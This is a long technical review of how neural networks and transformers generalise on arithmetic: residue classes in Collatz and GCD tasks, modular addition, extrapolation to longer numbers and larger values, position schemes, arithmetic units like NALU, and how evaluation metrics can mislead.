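The base in which numbers are written can also make one residue class harder than another. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to compute one step of the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd n with 3n+1. With slightly too little training data, models using bases 2, 8 and 16 were nearly perfect on even inputs and much worse on odd ones. In base 6, accuracy was about the same for both classes.

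Carries explain this. To multiply by 3 in base 8, a model must know the carry into each digit from the digit to its right. For the digit 5, the product is 15 and the outgoing carry is 1, but an incoming carry of 1 raises the total to 16 and the outgoing carry to 2. A carry can therefore affect digits far to the left. In base 6, each digit's outgoing carry is the same whatever the incoming carry, so 5 always carries 2. Halving in any even base needs only two neighbouring digits for each digit of the result.

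Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured how many different training numbers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. It needed about 400 in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8. When 5n+1 replaced 3n+1, it needed about 10,000 in base 6 but fewer than 500 in base 10. With enough examples, accuracy reached nearly 100% in all the bases in the main experiment. A gap between odd and even inputs can therefore reflect the base, the operation and the size of the training set.

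The same study warns against relying on linear probes to tell whether a model has learned residue classes. A probe recovered n modulo 16 perfectly from a base-8 model's internal activity, but it did equally well on an untrained network and on the input digits.

### Hard classes and rare classes

A class may also score poorly because the training data contains few examples of it. In the Collatz data, the classes that models learn last are also the rarest. The pair (1,1) makes up a quarter of the inputs, while all inputs with k of 5 or more make up 6.25%.

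Charton and Narayanan tried to separate the two explanations by training models on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally common, then testing them on the original mix. In odd bases, accuracy fell to about 1% or below. It also fell in most even bases, including from 89.5% to 49.3% in base 50, but it rose from just under 100% to 100% in bases 24 and 48.

In those two bases, rarity probably explains the few remaining errors. The odd-base results do not show whether the classes learned late are hard or just rare, because the new training data stopped the models from learning even the easy ones. Charton and Narayanan suggest that to start learning, odd-base models need the natural frequencies, in which the simplest cases dominate.

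Changing the training data helped the base-10 model learn more greatest common divisors. It learned 48 instead of 13 when small operands became more common, although each divisor was as common as before. When large divisors became more common too, it learned 65. The model could therefore learn classes it had missed with the original data.

When every answer was made equally common, the base-10 model still grouped pairs by the divisors it recognised, but the answer it gave for each group changed from one epoch to the next (an epoch here is 300,000 training examples). Over three epochs, accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4%, while the number of different answers it got right, out of 100, stayed at 14 or 15. Most of the drop came from the largest group, which includes all pairs with no common divisor greater than 1. The model answered 1 for that group in the first epoch and something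 else in the next two.

### Classes inside modular arithmetic

Models can also use residue classes internally without failing class by class. The standard example is the Chinese remainder theorem, which states that if a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor greater than 1, the remainders for those factors determine the remainder for the whole. For modulus 91, which is 7 × 13, suppose a sum leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 that meets both conditions is 10, so the sum is 10 modulo 91.

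McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks use an approximate version of this method. As the input number increases, the response of each unit in the network's first layer rises and falls at regular intervals, roughly like a wave. For modulus 66, a wave with 11 cycles repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder modulo 6, which form an exact residue class.

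The modulus 67 is prime, so it has no such classes. A wave with 11 cycles nearly repeats after 6 numbers, because 6 × 11 = 66 is just short of 67, so it gives 0, 6 and 12 similar but unequal values. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Waves with different numbers of cycles pick out different groups, and the right answer is the number that best fits them all. The number of waves a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

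McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the first-layer units with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. With modulus 66, every network design favoured waves that match exact classes. But networks often learned only one such wave, alongside others that matched no exact class. The two kinds seemed to work the same way.

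On this account, every answer draws on several groups at once, so there is no reason to expect a network to master one group and fail on the next, as the Collatz models did. The groups also need not match the class that a researcher holds out. In addition modulo 97, adding 7 can even take a number out of the class of 3 modulo 7. The number 94 is in that class, but 94 + 7 is 101, which wraps round to 4, and 4 is not in the class.

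*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that multiply modulo a number with several prime factors. Internally, these networks group numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. For modulus 6, the groups are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. The main network analysed, for modulus 165, got the whole multiplication table right, so the results show how it arranges numbers but not which ones it gets wrong.

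Modular exponentiation, where the model must find the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c, provides direct evidence of success by class. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, varied c from 1 to 100 and tracked accuracy for each value. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy for all the multiples of 23 in that range (23, 46, 69 and 92) rose together from 20% to 100%. Accuracy jumped similarly for multiples of 31, 39 and 47, while it had reached 100% within the first 100 epochs for a few small values of c, such as 2, 10 and 12.

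The Chinese remainder theorem probably explains the shared jumps. The remainders modulo 23 and modulo 2 together determine the remainder modulo 46, so a model that already handles the moduli 2, 3 and 4 only needs to learn 23 to handle 46, 69 and 92. Africa and colleagues suspected that the model's embeddings would reflect these relations, but they found no clear grouping by multiples of 23.

They saw no such jumps when they sorted the problems by a, b or the answer. As with the Collatz models, the pattern appears only if the researcher sorts by the right quantity, which is the modulus written in the problem for exponentiation and the binary ending of the input for the long Collatz step.

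### What to compare a held-out class with

Ordinary addition has no loops of varying length, but its classes can still differ in difficulty. In the running example, the units column never carries if a ends in 0, but carries for nine out of ten values of b if a ends in 9. Suppose a model correctly answers every sum without a carry in the units column, but only 80% of the others. It would score 100% on the class 0 modulo 10 and 82% on the class 9 modulo 10, even if both classes were fully present in training.

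The class of 3 modulo 7 is more typical, with its 14 numbers producing a carry in the units column in 42% of their sums, compared with 45% for the whole table. The same model would score about 92% on this class and 91% overall.

A low score on a held-out class therefore needs to be compared with the score of a model that trained on the class under otherwise matching conditions. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* trained one model without 5 in the units place and compared it with a model that had trained on such sums. With answers in the usual digit order, the comparison model still made more than half as many errors on these sums as the first model, so the missing examples explain less than half of the first model's errors.

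The base-11 Collatz model gives a more extreme case. With both classes in its training data, it scored below 0.1% on the class of 15 modulo 16 and 99.9% on the class of 9. If a new model trained without one of these classes scored zero on it, the missing examples would explain almost none of the failure for the class of 15, but nearly all of it for the class of 9.

The timing of the comparison matters too. In one of Charton's base-1000 experiments on greatest common divisors, the model solved 0.2% of pairs with the answer 3 at epoch 188 and 93% five epochs later. A comparison at epoch 188 would have made the class look just as hard with training examples as without them.

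## What happens when numbers written in digits leave the training range?

For a model that reads digits, the difficulty of a range split depends on where the training range ends, because moving from 79 to 80 changes the input less than moving from 99 to 100.

### A new value, a new digit or a new place

Every number outside the training range has a new value. It may also contain a digit in a place where that digit never appeared in training, as 80 does for a model trained on 0 to 79. Or it may have more digits than any training number, as 100 does for a model trained on 0 to 99.

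| Training numbers | Test numbers | New value | New digit in a known place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 without 33–37 | 33–37 | yes | no | no |
| 0–79 | 80–99 | yes | 8 and 9 in the tens | no |
| 0–99 | 100–999 | yes | no | hundreds |
| 0–99, written 000–099 | 100–999 | yes | 1 to 9 in the hundreds | no |
| 0–99 | the same numbers, written 000–099 | no | no | hundreds |

The last two rows show the effect of leading zeros. If the training data write 7 as 007, every training operand has a 0 in the hundreds place, so the 1 in 100 is a new digit in a place the model has already seen. If only the test data use the extra zero, the model has never seen a digit in the hundreds place, although every value is familiar.

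The range split from 0 to 79 also removes column rules. Shintani's lookup program would score 0% on the 3,600 held-out sums, because each has an 8 or 9 in the tens place and no training sum does. Commutativity does not help, since the swapped sums are held out too. A program that used one table for both columns would solve the 1,980 held-out sums (55%) whose units column does not carry. Its table would include 8+3 from the units column, but not 8+3 with an incoming carry, because nothing carries into the units.

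A neural network might instead treat the new digit as a familiar one. In Zeng and colleagues' single-digit problems, the model trained without 9 as an operand most often treated 9 as 6.

### Upward and downward generalisation

In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two directions in which a test can leave the training range. They train on problems whose longer operand has exactly n digits. Upward generalisation is success on operands longer than n digits, and downward generalisation is success when both operands are shorter.

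In the running example, 9,900 of the 10,000 sums have at least one two-digit operand. A model trained on these could be tested downward on the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and upward on sums such as 147+238. The downward test is also outside the training support. With leading zeros, 7+5 becomes 07+05, and no training sum has a 0 in the tens place of both operands.

Xu and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 sums whose longer operand had four digits. The models used absolute positions, which give each slot in the sequence its own learned values. They scored 100% on sums with one to four digits and 0% on sums with five to nine. Training on five or six digits instead raised the cutoff by one or two digits but didn't otherwise change the pattern.

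A model trained only on pairs of four-digit numbers generalised less well to shorter numbers. It scored 100% on one-, two- and four-digit sums but only 72.6% on three-digit ones.

The model should fail more thoroughly if training also excludes small leading digits. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues consider training on sums in which both operands begin with 6 or more. For two-digit numbers, these sums run from 60+60=120 to 99+99=198, so the hundreds digit is always 1 and the model never learns when it should be 0. By their argument, the model would also write the 1 for shorter sums, giving 2+5 an answer of at least 100.

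### Dropping the extra digits

A score of 0% on longer sums could come from random errors, but these models make very regular ones. In an earlier paper, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a small transformer on three-digit sums. It correctly answered 349+705 with 1,054. It gave the same answer to 1,349+2,705, where the right answer is 4,054, so it had ignored both thousands digits. Across all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, its answers matched this rule:

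model's answer = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000).

Here a mod 1000 is the number formed by the last three digits of a. For training on n-digit numbers, 10ⁿ replaces 1000. A model trained on two-digit sums would answer 147 + 238 with 47 + 38 = 85 instead of 385.

The rule follows from what each place contained during training. Both papers pad numbers with zeros at the front, so the higher places are present in training but always hold 0. Take n = 2 and consider the answer one place at a time:

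- **Units and tens.** Training includes all the digits and carries that can occur in these columns, so the model learns to add them.
- **Hundreds.** Both operands have 0 here, so the correct digit is just the carry from the tens, either 0 or 1. The model learns to write the carry and has no reason to use the operands' hundreds digits.
- **Higher places.** The correct digit is always 0, and the model writes 0.

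When the test numbers have a 1 and a 2 in their hundreds places, the model still writes only the carry. Similarly, in the parity example, the learned rule left out a bit that never varied in training.

Exact match gives the four-digit model no credit on longer sums, although the model had learned four-digit addition perfectly and applied it to the last four digits of each number. When Xu and colleagues scored its answers against this truncated rule instead, it was right 100% of the time at every length from one to nine digits.

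The theorem behind this result applies to transformers with absolute positions, trained without limit on operands of at least two digits. Xu and colleagues label their statement of it informal. The proof also assumes that digits that never varied in training have no effect on the output. The training data alone do not guarantee this, so the experiments are needed to show that trained models do ignore such digits.

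### Truncation and modular addition

A model that drops the leading digits can still get modular addition right, because only the remainder of the sum matters. How often it gets the right answer depends on the modulus p.

Split each operand into the part the model drops and the last n digits, which it keeps:

a = 10ⁿ·A + a₀ and b = 10ⁿ·B + b₀.

The model returns the remainder of a₀ + b₀, while the right answer is the remainder of a + b. These remainders agree exactly when p divides the dropped amount, 10ⁿ·(A + B). Some of the factors of p may already be present in 10ⁿ. Their product is the greatest common divisor, gcd(p, 10ⁿ), and A + B has to supply the rest, which is p′ = p / gcd(p, 10ⁿ). The model is therefore right when A + B is a multiple of p′. For long random operands this happens about once in p′ cases, so

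accuracy ≈ 1/p′ = gcd(p, 10ⁿ) / p.

The formula requires p to be smaller than 10ⁿ. Xu and colleagues tested it with models trained on four-digit operands.

| Modulus p | gcd(p, 10,000) | Predicted accuracy | Measured, 5 digits | Measured, 6–9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 99.3% | 91.4–95.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.0% | 0.9–1.2% |
| 150 | 50 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 32.3–33.7% |
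| 200 | 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 93.5–98.9% |
| 201 | 1 | 0.50% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% |

For 12345+6 modulo 101, the model drops the leading 1 and computes 2345+6 = 2351, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 101. The correct sum, 12351, leaves a remainder of 29. The model's answer is 1 too low because the dropped 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1.

The derivation also explains the zeros in the table. With two five-digit operands, A and B are single digits, so A + B is at most 18 and cannot be a multiple of 101. With six-digit operands, A + B can reach 198, so it can be a multiple of 101 but not of 201. The model for modulus 201 therefore scored 0.0% at six digits and 0.4% to 0.5% from seven digits on.

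The results agree closely with the predictions, though the models were not all trained the same way. Xu and colleagues also trained the modulus 150 model on some shorter sums, because it took longer to train. On longer numbers, the models for moduli 50 and 200 fell several percentage points short of the predicted 100%.

These range-split scores can easily mislead readers. The model for modulus 150 is right on a third of longer numbers, 50 times the rate expected from guessing, even though it has learned nothing about the leading digits. The model for modulus 100 scores 100% because the answer doesn't depend on the leading digits.

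In the earlier *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models on operands with up to five digits. On addition modulo 100, models with absolute positions were 99.5% accurate at six digits, but 73.3% at ten and 21.3% at twenty. Xu and colleagues cite this study for the contrast between modulus 100, where models extrapolate, and modulus 101, where they fail. But none of Jelassi and colleagues' models learned addition modulo 101 even with five-digit operands, so their low scores on longer numbers cannot be used to judge extrapolation.

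### The same sums with an extra zero

Xu and colleagues kept the layout the same and changed only the digits in the higher places. Shintani tested a change of layout separately. A one-layer transformer was the best of the models trained on all the two-digit sums. It scored 0.920 on those sums in the usual form, such as 49+07=056, but 0.0008 when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056, although every value had appeared in training.

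This model could not even add 49 and 7 in the new layout. A test on three-digit numbers alone would have hidden that, because a low score on sums like 241+320 looks like an inability to add larger numbers.

Adding the three-digit layout of the same 10,000 sums to the training data raised the score in that layout to 0.4426 but lowered the score in the original layout to 0.5886. It did not help with real three-digit sums such as 241+320, which scored 0.0000. Shintani also tried several position schemes without the extra training data, including simplified versions of published ones, and none scored above 0.0006 in the three-digit layout. Two of them predicted more individual characters correctly, 33% and 36% compared with 20%.

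The remaining experiments added targeted examples to find out what else was wrong. The first fault was in the hundreds place. In all 10,000 training answers, the hundreds digit is 0 or 1 and equals the carry from the tens, so the model had learned to use that digit as a carry marker. The same behaviour follows from Xu and colleagues' argument. Adding examples aimed at this fault reversed the model's preference for the carry over the correct digit, but adding the same number of familiar examples did not.

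After this repair, the model got the top two digits of the answer right in 69% of three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. It also got both lower digits right in only 5% of those cases.

In the next stage, Shintani started from a model with the carry fault repaired and compared different kinds of extra examples. The most effective ones taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits.

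| Model and extra examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, before carry repair | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| One layer, examples aimed at carries | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| One layer, later stage, control examples | 0.310 | 0.416 | 0.390 |
| One layer, later stage, lower digits only | 0.396 | 0.512 | 0.468 |
| One layer, later stage, lower digits with correct upper digits | 0.541 | 0.700 | 0.585 |
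| Two layers, lower digits with correct upper digits | 0.733 | 0.753 | 0.716 |

When the two-layer model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only wrong digit in 95% to 97% of cases. That digit tended to be too low when nothing carried into the hundreds and too high when something did. Examples aimed at this error raised the score on sums that carry into the thousands from 0.664 to 0.822, averaged over ten runs.

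The stages show how a single score near zero can mask several faults. Because each repair changed the training data, the later scores do not measure upward generalisation from two-digit sums. The models are tiny, and larger ones might not fail in the same order.

### Relative positions

Relative positions encode the distance between two digits, so a rule learned for one column can apply to another, as in Chen and colleagues' attention models. Jelassi and colleagues compared relative with absolute positions on ordinary addition, again training on numbers with up to five digits. Their best model with absolute positions got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, and no model with absolute positions solved any 10-, 15- or 20-digit sums. A model with relative positions scored 99.9% at 10 digits, 97.2% at 15 and 21.3% at 20.

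Carrying does not explain why models with absolute positions failed. When Jelassi and colleagues removed carrying from the task, so that 99 and 35 gave 24, these models still failed on longer numbers, while models with relative positions still succeeded. Carries did matter for the errors that one model with relative positions still made on 20-digit sums. Nearly all of its failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row, and its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits.

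Xu and colleagues also give a theorem for relative positions. A model trained on n-digit numbers can learn how a column depends on the n−1 columns to its right. It then fails only if a carry comes from further away, which requires the digits in each of those n−1 columns to add up to 9. The chance of this at any one column is about 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 10,000 for five-digit training. Even over 20 columns, such cases would lower the score by well under 1%. The measured score of 21.3% is far lower than this implies, so the theorem describes what relative positions make possible with unlimited training and does not predict how well a trained model will do.

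The theorem does not apply to a modulus such as 101. Ordinary addition uses the same rule in every column. Modulo 101, however, the digit 1 contributes 1 in the units place, 10 in the tens, 100 in the hundreds and 91 in the thousands, so a rule learned for one column is wrong for the next.

Relative positions were not enough for multiplication, so Jelassi and colleagues added a few long problems to the training set. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples involved a 35-digit number, accuracy at that length rose from zero to nearly 100%, but the model learned no other new lengths. When the added problems covered only even lengths, the model succeeded only on even lengths. A high score at one length is therefore weak evidence about the lengths below it, and a few long problems accidentally left in the training set can change the result of a range test.

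### Positions that follow place value

Transformers without a special position scheme still fail soon after the training range. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, the models scored zero on addition with seven to ten digits, whatever other tasks they had trained on. *Rational Transductors* (2026) reports 0% accuracy at 100 digits for a standard transformer trained on numbers with 10 to 40 digits. The model used learned position embeddings for up to 5,000 positions, but the training sums never used most of them. A version with an added component that can track the carry learned the task.

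Scoring each digit separately can make such failures look milder. The plain transformer in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) was trained on numbers of up to eight digits. At nine digits, when given the correct preceding tokens, it predicted 58.6% of the answer's tokens correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get about 0.5% of ten-digit answers entirely right. At 32 digits, every model in the comparison averaged between 14.9% and 16.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing digits at random.

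*Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives the same position label to all digits with the same place value. In 653+049, the 3 and the 9 share one label, the 5 and the 4 another, and the 6 and the 0 a third. The answer's digits use the same labels. The model can therefore find the digits it has to add without counting along the sequence.

The labels start from a random number in each training problem. A two-digit sum might use labels 6 and 7 one time and 150 and 151 the next, so every label is trained even though no long number appears. A longer number then has more columns at once, but no untrained places. Models that used random starting labels without aligning the digits still did not extend well to longer sums.

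Aligned models trained on up to 10 digits kept a median exact match above 95% up to 70 digits. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200. The researchers set the highest label so that the models could take sums of at most 200 digits, so the last figure may understate what the models learned. The researchers also chose which version of each trained model to report by its loss on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced the reported results even though they were not used to adjust the weights.

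Shintani's version of aligned positions scored zero when the layout changed. This need not conflict with Cho and colleagues' result, because Shintani's version was simplified and its training data contained only one number length. Cho and colleagues' models were trained on many lengths and could learn that the layout varies.

A follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), combined aligned positions with written-out running totals. The models were trained on up to 10 operands of up to 10 digits and reached a median accuracy of at least 90% with up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits. Models using either of two other position schemes wrote out the same totals but failed completely at 13 operands of 13 digits.

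A model can score low because it meets untrained positions or because it failed to learn the task. To separate these causes, Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the sequence length fixed and varied the distance between an item and where the model had to copy it. Accuracy dropped outside the trained distances, although every position was familiar. They studied copying rather than addition, but a carry or a pair of matching digits can also span an unfamiliar distance in a longer sum.

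In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a standard transformer without position labels on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 17-digit sums, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits and so on. It was nearly perfect up to 100 digits. No one supplied correct answers beyond 16 digits, but by the time the model reached 100 digits, it had trained on sums of every shorter length. Each round therefore extended the range by only one digit.

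### Learning the steps instead of the answers

The longest extrapolation so far comes from a different kind of model. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to add on a grid, as a person does on squared paper. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. For decimal addition, it trained on 250 worked examples with at most three digits per number. These recorded every symbol and move, but not the internal state of the program that produced them. The best networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake. By comparison, according to the paper, transformer methods extrapolate to two to seven times the training length.

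The network sees one cell at a time and has no position labels, so the 5,000th column looks the same as the third, and new digit places pose no problem. The worked steps also provide more information than answers alone. The result shows that the whole set-up succeeded, but it does not show that a model trained only on short sums and their answers would generalise to numbers as long. Success also varied with the training schedule.

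The short training examples did not determine this outcome, because a faulty rule can also fit them. For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues built a controller, a small program with 14 internal states, that reproduces every correct step on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The correct controller has 11 states. Six of the trained network configurations were large enough to represent the faulty controller, yet five of them still passed at 5,000 digits. Training evidently favoured the correct rule, for reasons that remain unclear.

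Results also depend on which long numbers are tested. In a random decimal sum, the two digits in a column add up to 9, and so pass on an incoming carry, only one time in ten. Even in a 5,000-digit sum, the longest run of such columns is typically three or four. An earlier model, the Neural GPU, was trained on 20-digit binary numbers and passed random tests at 2,000 digits, but later researchers found that it failed on long carries and on symmetric inputs. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 999…9 + 999…9. At 5,000 digits, that sum takes about 50 million steps, all of which must be right. By this stricter standard, the Neural GPU did not get beyond its training length.

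Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can compute, for every pair of such controllers, a length beyond which further testing is unnecessary. They therefore extracted small discrete controllers from their trained networks and proved that these add numbers of any length correctly. The proof extends to the networks if their internal states stay within the patterns observed during extraction. The experiments support this condition but do not prove it.

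## What happens when numbers are given as real values?

If a network receives each number as a single real value, moving from 99 to 100 only makes the input slightly larger, without introducing a new symbol, digit or place. A range split therefore has none of the complications of digit positions.

In an early range test that still used digits, Nam, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Number Sequence Prediction Problems for Evaluating Computational Powers of Neural Networks*, gave a network eight terms of a sequence, each written as a row of digits, and had it predict the next four. For arithmetic sequences such as 5, 8, 11, 14, they drew the first two terms from 0 to 20,000 in training and from 20,000 to 30,000 in validation. Later terms can still overlap, which makes the test easier than these ranges suggest. For example, a training sequence that begins 5,000, 15,000 continues with 25,000, which lies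 in the validation range.

### Why ordinary networks fail on larger values

*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* includes a simple test with real values, in which a network must return its input unchanged. After training networks on values from −5 to 5, the researchers tested them on every whole number from −1000 to 1000. A network that always answered 0 would have a mean error of 500. The results depended on the units' activation function.

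| Activation function | Mean error, averaged over 100 networks |
|---|---|
| none | below 0.0001 |
| PReLU | 14.7 |
| ReLU | 83.6 |
| sigmoid | 493.2 |
| tanh | 493.7 |

Tanh and sigmoid flatten out for large inputs, so the network's output does too. A network that output 6 for every number above 6, and −6 for every number below −6, would have a mean error of about 494, very close to the measured values.

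ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces joined at bends, and after the last bend it continues in a straight line. Training on inputs from −5 to 5 only loosely constrains the slope of that line. If the slope is 0.83 instead of 1, the error is less than 1 at an input of 5 but 170 at an input of 1000.

A network with no activation function succeeds because it can only multiply its inputs by weights and add the results. The same restriction prevents it from multiplying two inputs together.

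### A unit built for arithmetic

The 2018 paper's neural arithmetic logic unit has an adding part and a multiplying part. The adding part is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no function applied afterwards to flatten large values. Each weight is tanh(u) × σ(v), where u and v are numbers adjusted during training and σ is the sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1. This formula is meant to draw the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, the values needed to subtract, ignore or add an input.

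The same error in the weights produces a larger error in the sum as the numbers grow. With both weights at exactly 1, the unit computes a+b for numbers of any size. With both at 0.99, it outputs 99 for 50+50, an error of 1, and 9,900 for 5,000+5,000, an error of 100.

The multiplying part uses the fact that log(ab) = log a + log b. It takes logarithms of the inputs, forms a weighted sum and converts the result back with the exponential function. A gate g, which is another adjustable quantity between 0 and 1, combines the two parts:

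output = g × (result of adding) + (1 − g) × (result of multiplying).

In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on integers from 0 to 99 and tested them on three- and four-digit integers. The networks had to add two integers or evaluate short programs with additions, subtractions and conditions. Three standard recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, learned both tasks within the training range. Only a network with the new unit also worked on the larger integers.

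Flattening also occurs in a task that is not pure arithmetic. An agent in a small grid world had to reach a red square at a specified time, and it was trained on times from 5 to 12. When given a later time, the standard agent still arrived at 12. An agent that also passed the time through the adding part did well up to 19, but it never arrived for times above 20.

### When a real-valued answer counts as right

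A network that outputs real values will rarely produce exactly 85 for 47+38, so exact match does not apply directly. Researchers often instead report the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers. Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, argue that this error is hard to interpret for a task where a solution is either correct or not.

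Averaging the error over several training runs makes it even harder to interpret. Suppose 98 of 100 runs learn addition with a squared error of 0.0001, while the other two fail with an error of 1,000. The average is about 20, which is far from the error of any individual run. Reporting a single run avoids this problem but does not show how often training succeeds.

Madsen and Johansen instead count successful runs. They shift each of the correct weights by ε = 0.00001, and a run succeeds if its mean squared error on the larger numbers is below the error of the shifted weights.

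For the running example, suppose a network trains on 0 to 99 and the test uses operands from 100 to 999. The nearly perfect solution computes (1−ε)a + (1−ε)b, so its error on each sum is ε(a+b). The average of (a+b)² over the test is about 1.34 million, which gives a threshold of

10⁻¹⁰ × 1,340,000 ≈ 0.00013.

The threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.012, which is much stricter than rounding to the nearest whole number. With both weights at 0.9999, the network's error never exceeds 0.2 on this test, so every rounded answer is right, but its mean squared error is about 0.013, a hundred times the threshold. The network should fail, because it would give wrong rounded answers for sums above 5,000.

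The right threshold also depends on the operation. In Madsen and Johansen's main benchmark, taken from the 2018 paper, each problem has 100 input values. The network must find two fixed groups of 25, add up each group and combine the two sums, for instance by multiplying them. Inputs lie between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test, where each group's sum averages 100. By a rough calculation, the threshold for squared error is about 0.16 when the two sums are multiplied but only 0.000016 when they are added, so an error of 0.1 would pass in multiplication but clearly fail in addition.

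### The earlier unit's success rate

The 2018 paper reported the unit's error on this kind of benchmark as a percentage of an untrained network's error. Outside the training range, the unit scored 0.0 for addition, subtraction and multiplication, where 0 is perfect. Madsen and Johansen trained it 100 times for each operation and found it far less reliable. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) introduced two more units, one for addition and subtraction and one for multiplication.

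| Operation | 2018 unit | Only its adding or multiplying part | 2020 units | Plain linear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 14% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | 98% | 0% |
| Division | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Madsen and Johansen do not think their findings contradict the original ones. A unit that succeeds in 14% of runs can still produce an excellent result in one of them.

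They give each success rate a 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's formula. For a success rate p in n runs, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 31 successes in 100 runs, the interval is 23% to 41%. For no successes in 100 runs, it is 0% to 4%, whereas the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width. The unit may therefore have a small chance of succeeding at multiplication, but it does not learn it reliably.

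The gate is one cause of the failures. Madsen and Johansen found that it settled on adding or multiplying almost at random, whatever the task required. Once the gate closes off the correct part, training no longer improves that part. The multiplying part can also divide, so a slightly negative weight on an input near zero produces a huge output, which disrupts training even when the task is multiplication.

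The 2020 multiplication unit gives up division. It computes a product with one factor for each input x:

factor = w·x + 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1.

With w = 1 the factor is x, and with w = 0 it is 1, which leaves the product unchanged. During training, a penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, but only after an initial period in which the weights can change without it.

The 98% success rate is for a narrower task than the 2018 unit was given. The designer has already chosen an adding layer followed by a multiplying layer, so the network only has to learn which inputs to use. When Madsen and Johansen used a gate to choose between their own two units, the network succeeded in 62% of multiplication runs and 37% of addition runs.

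Success also depends on the training interval. No model in the comparison learned multiplication when the inputs lay between 1.1 and 1.2 in training and between 1.2 and 6 in the test. This may be because inputs in such a narrow interval hardly differ, which makes it hard to tell which of them affect the answer.

### Scores that flatter the model

Division shows how a relative score can hide a failure. The 2018 unit's squared error was 0.0625 within the training range and 0.292 outside it, nearly five times as large. The untrained network's error rose much more, from 1.175 to 41.56. The unit's score, which is its error as a percentage of the untrained network's error, therefore improved from 5.3 to 0.7. Madsen and Johansen point out that a network that could divide would have a small error in both ranges.

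A success threshold can also count wrong solutions as successes. In another experiment, networks learned to add up sequences of ten handwritten digits and were tested on sequences of up to 1,000. The threshold came from networks with a correct adding layer that still had to learn to read the digits. A correct network should succeed at every length, but without one of the training penalties, the new addition unit succeeded more often on very long sequences than on shorter ones. Some runs had only learned the average digit, which was accurate enough to pass on very long sequences.

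Average convergence times can also mislead. Madsen and Johansen check the test error every 1,000 steps and record when it first falls below the threshold, so their times cover only successful runs. On addition, successful ReLU networks took 76,000 steps on average, compared with 390,000 for the 2020 addition unit. But only 62% of the ReLU runs succeeded, while all the runs with the addition unit did. The addition unit's median was 18,000 steps, against 62,000 for ReLU, so a minority of slow runs accounts for the unit's high average.

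### Transformers that infer a function from examples

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained small transformers to read pairs of real values, x and f(x), from an unknown function f(x) = ax + b, then predict f for a new x. Each prompt uses a new function, so the model has to work out the function from the examples. Two pairs are enough to determine a and b, and standard linear regression solves every such problem exactly.

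One set of models was trained with a, b and x all between −5 and 5, so f(x) could not exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30 in training. When Naim and colleagues tested the largest model on f(x) = 9x, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then levelled off. For example, x = 4 is well within the training range for x, but the correct answer, 36, is larger than any answer in training. The predictions became erratic when the correct answer was much further outside the range of training answers.

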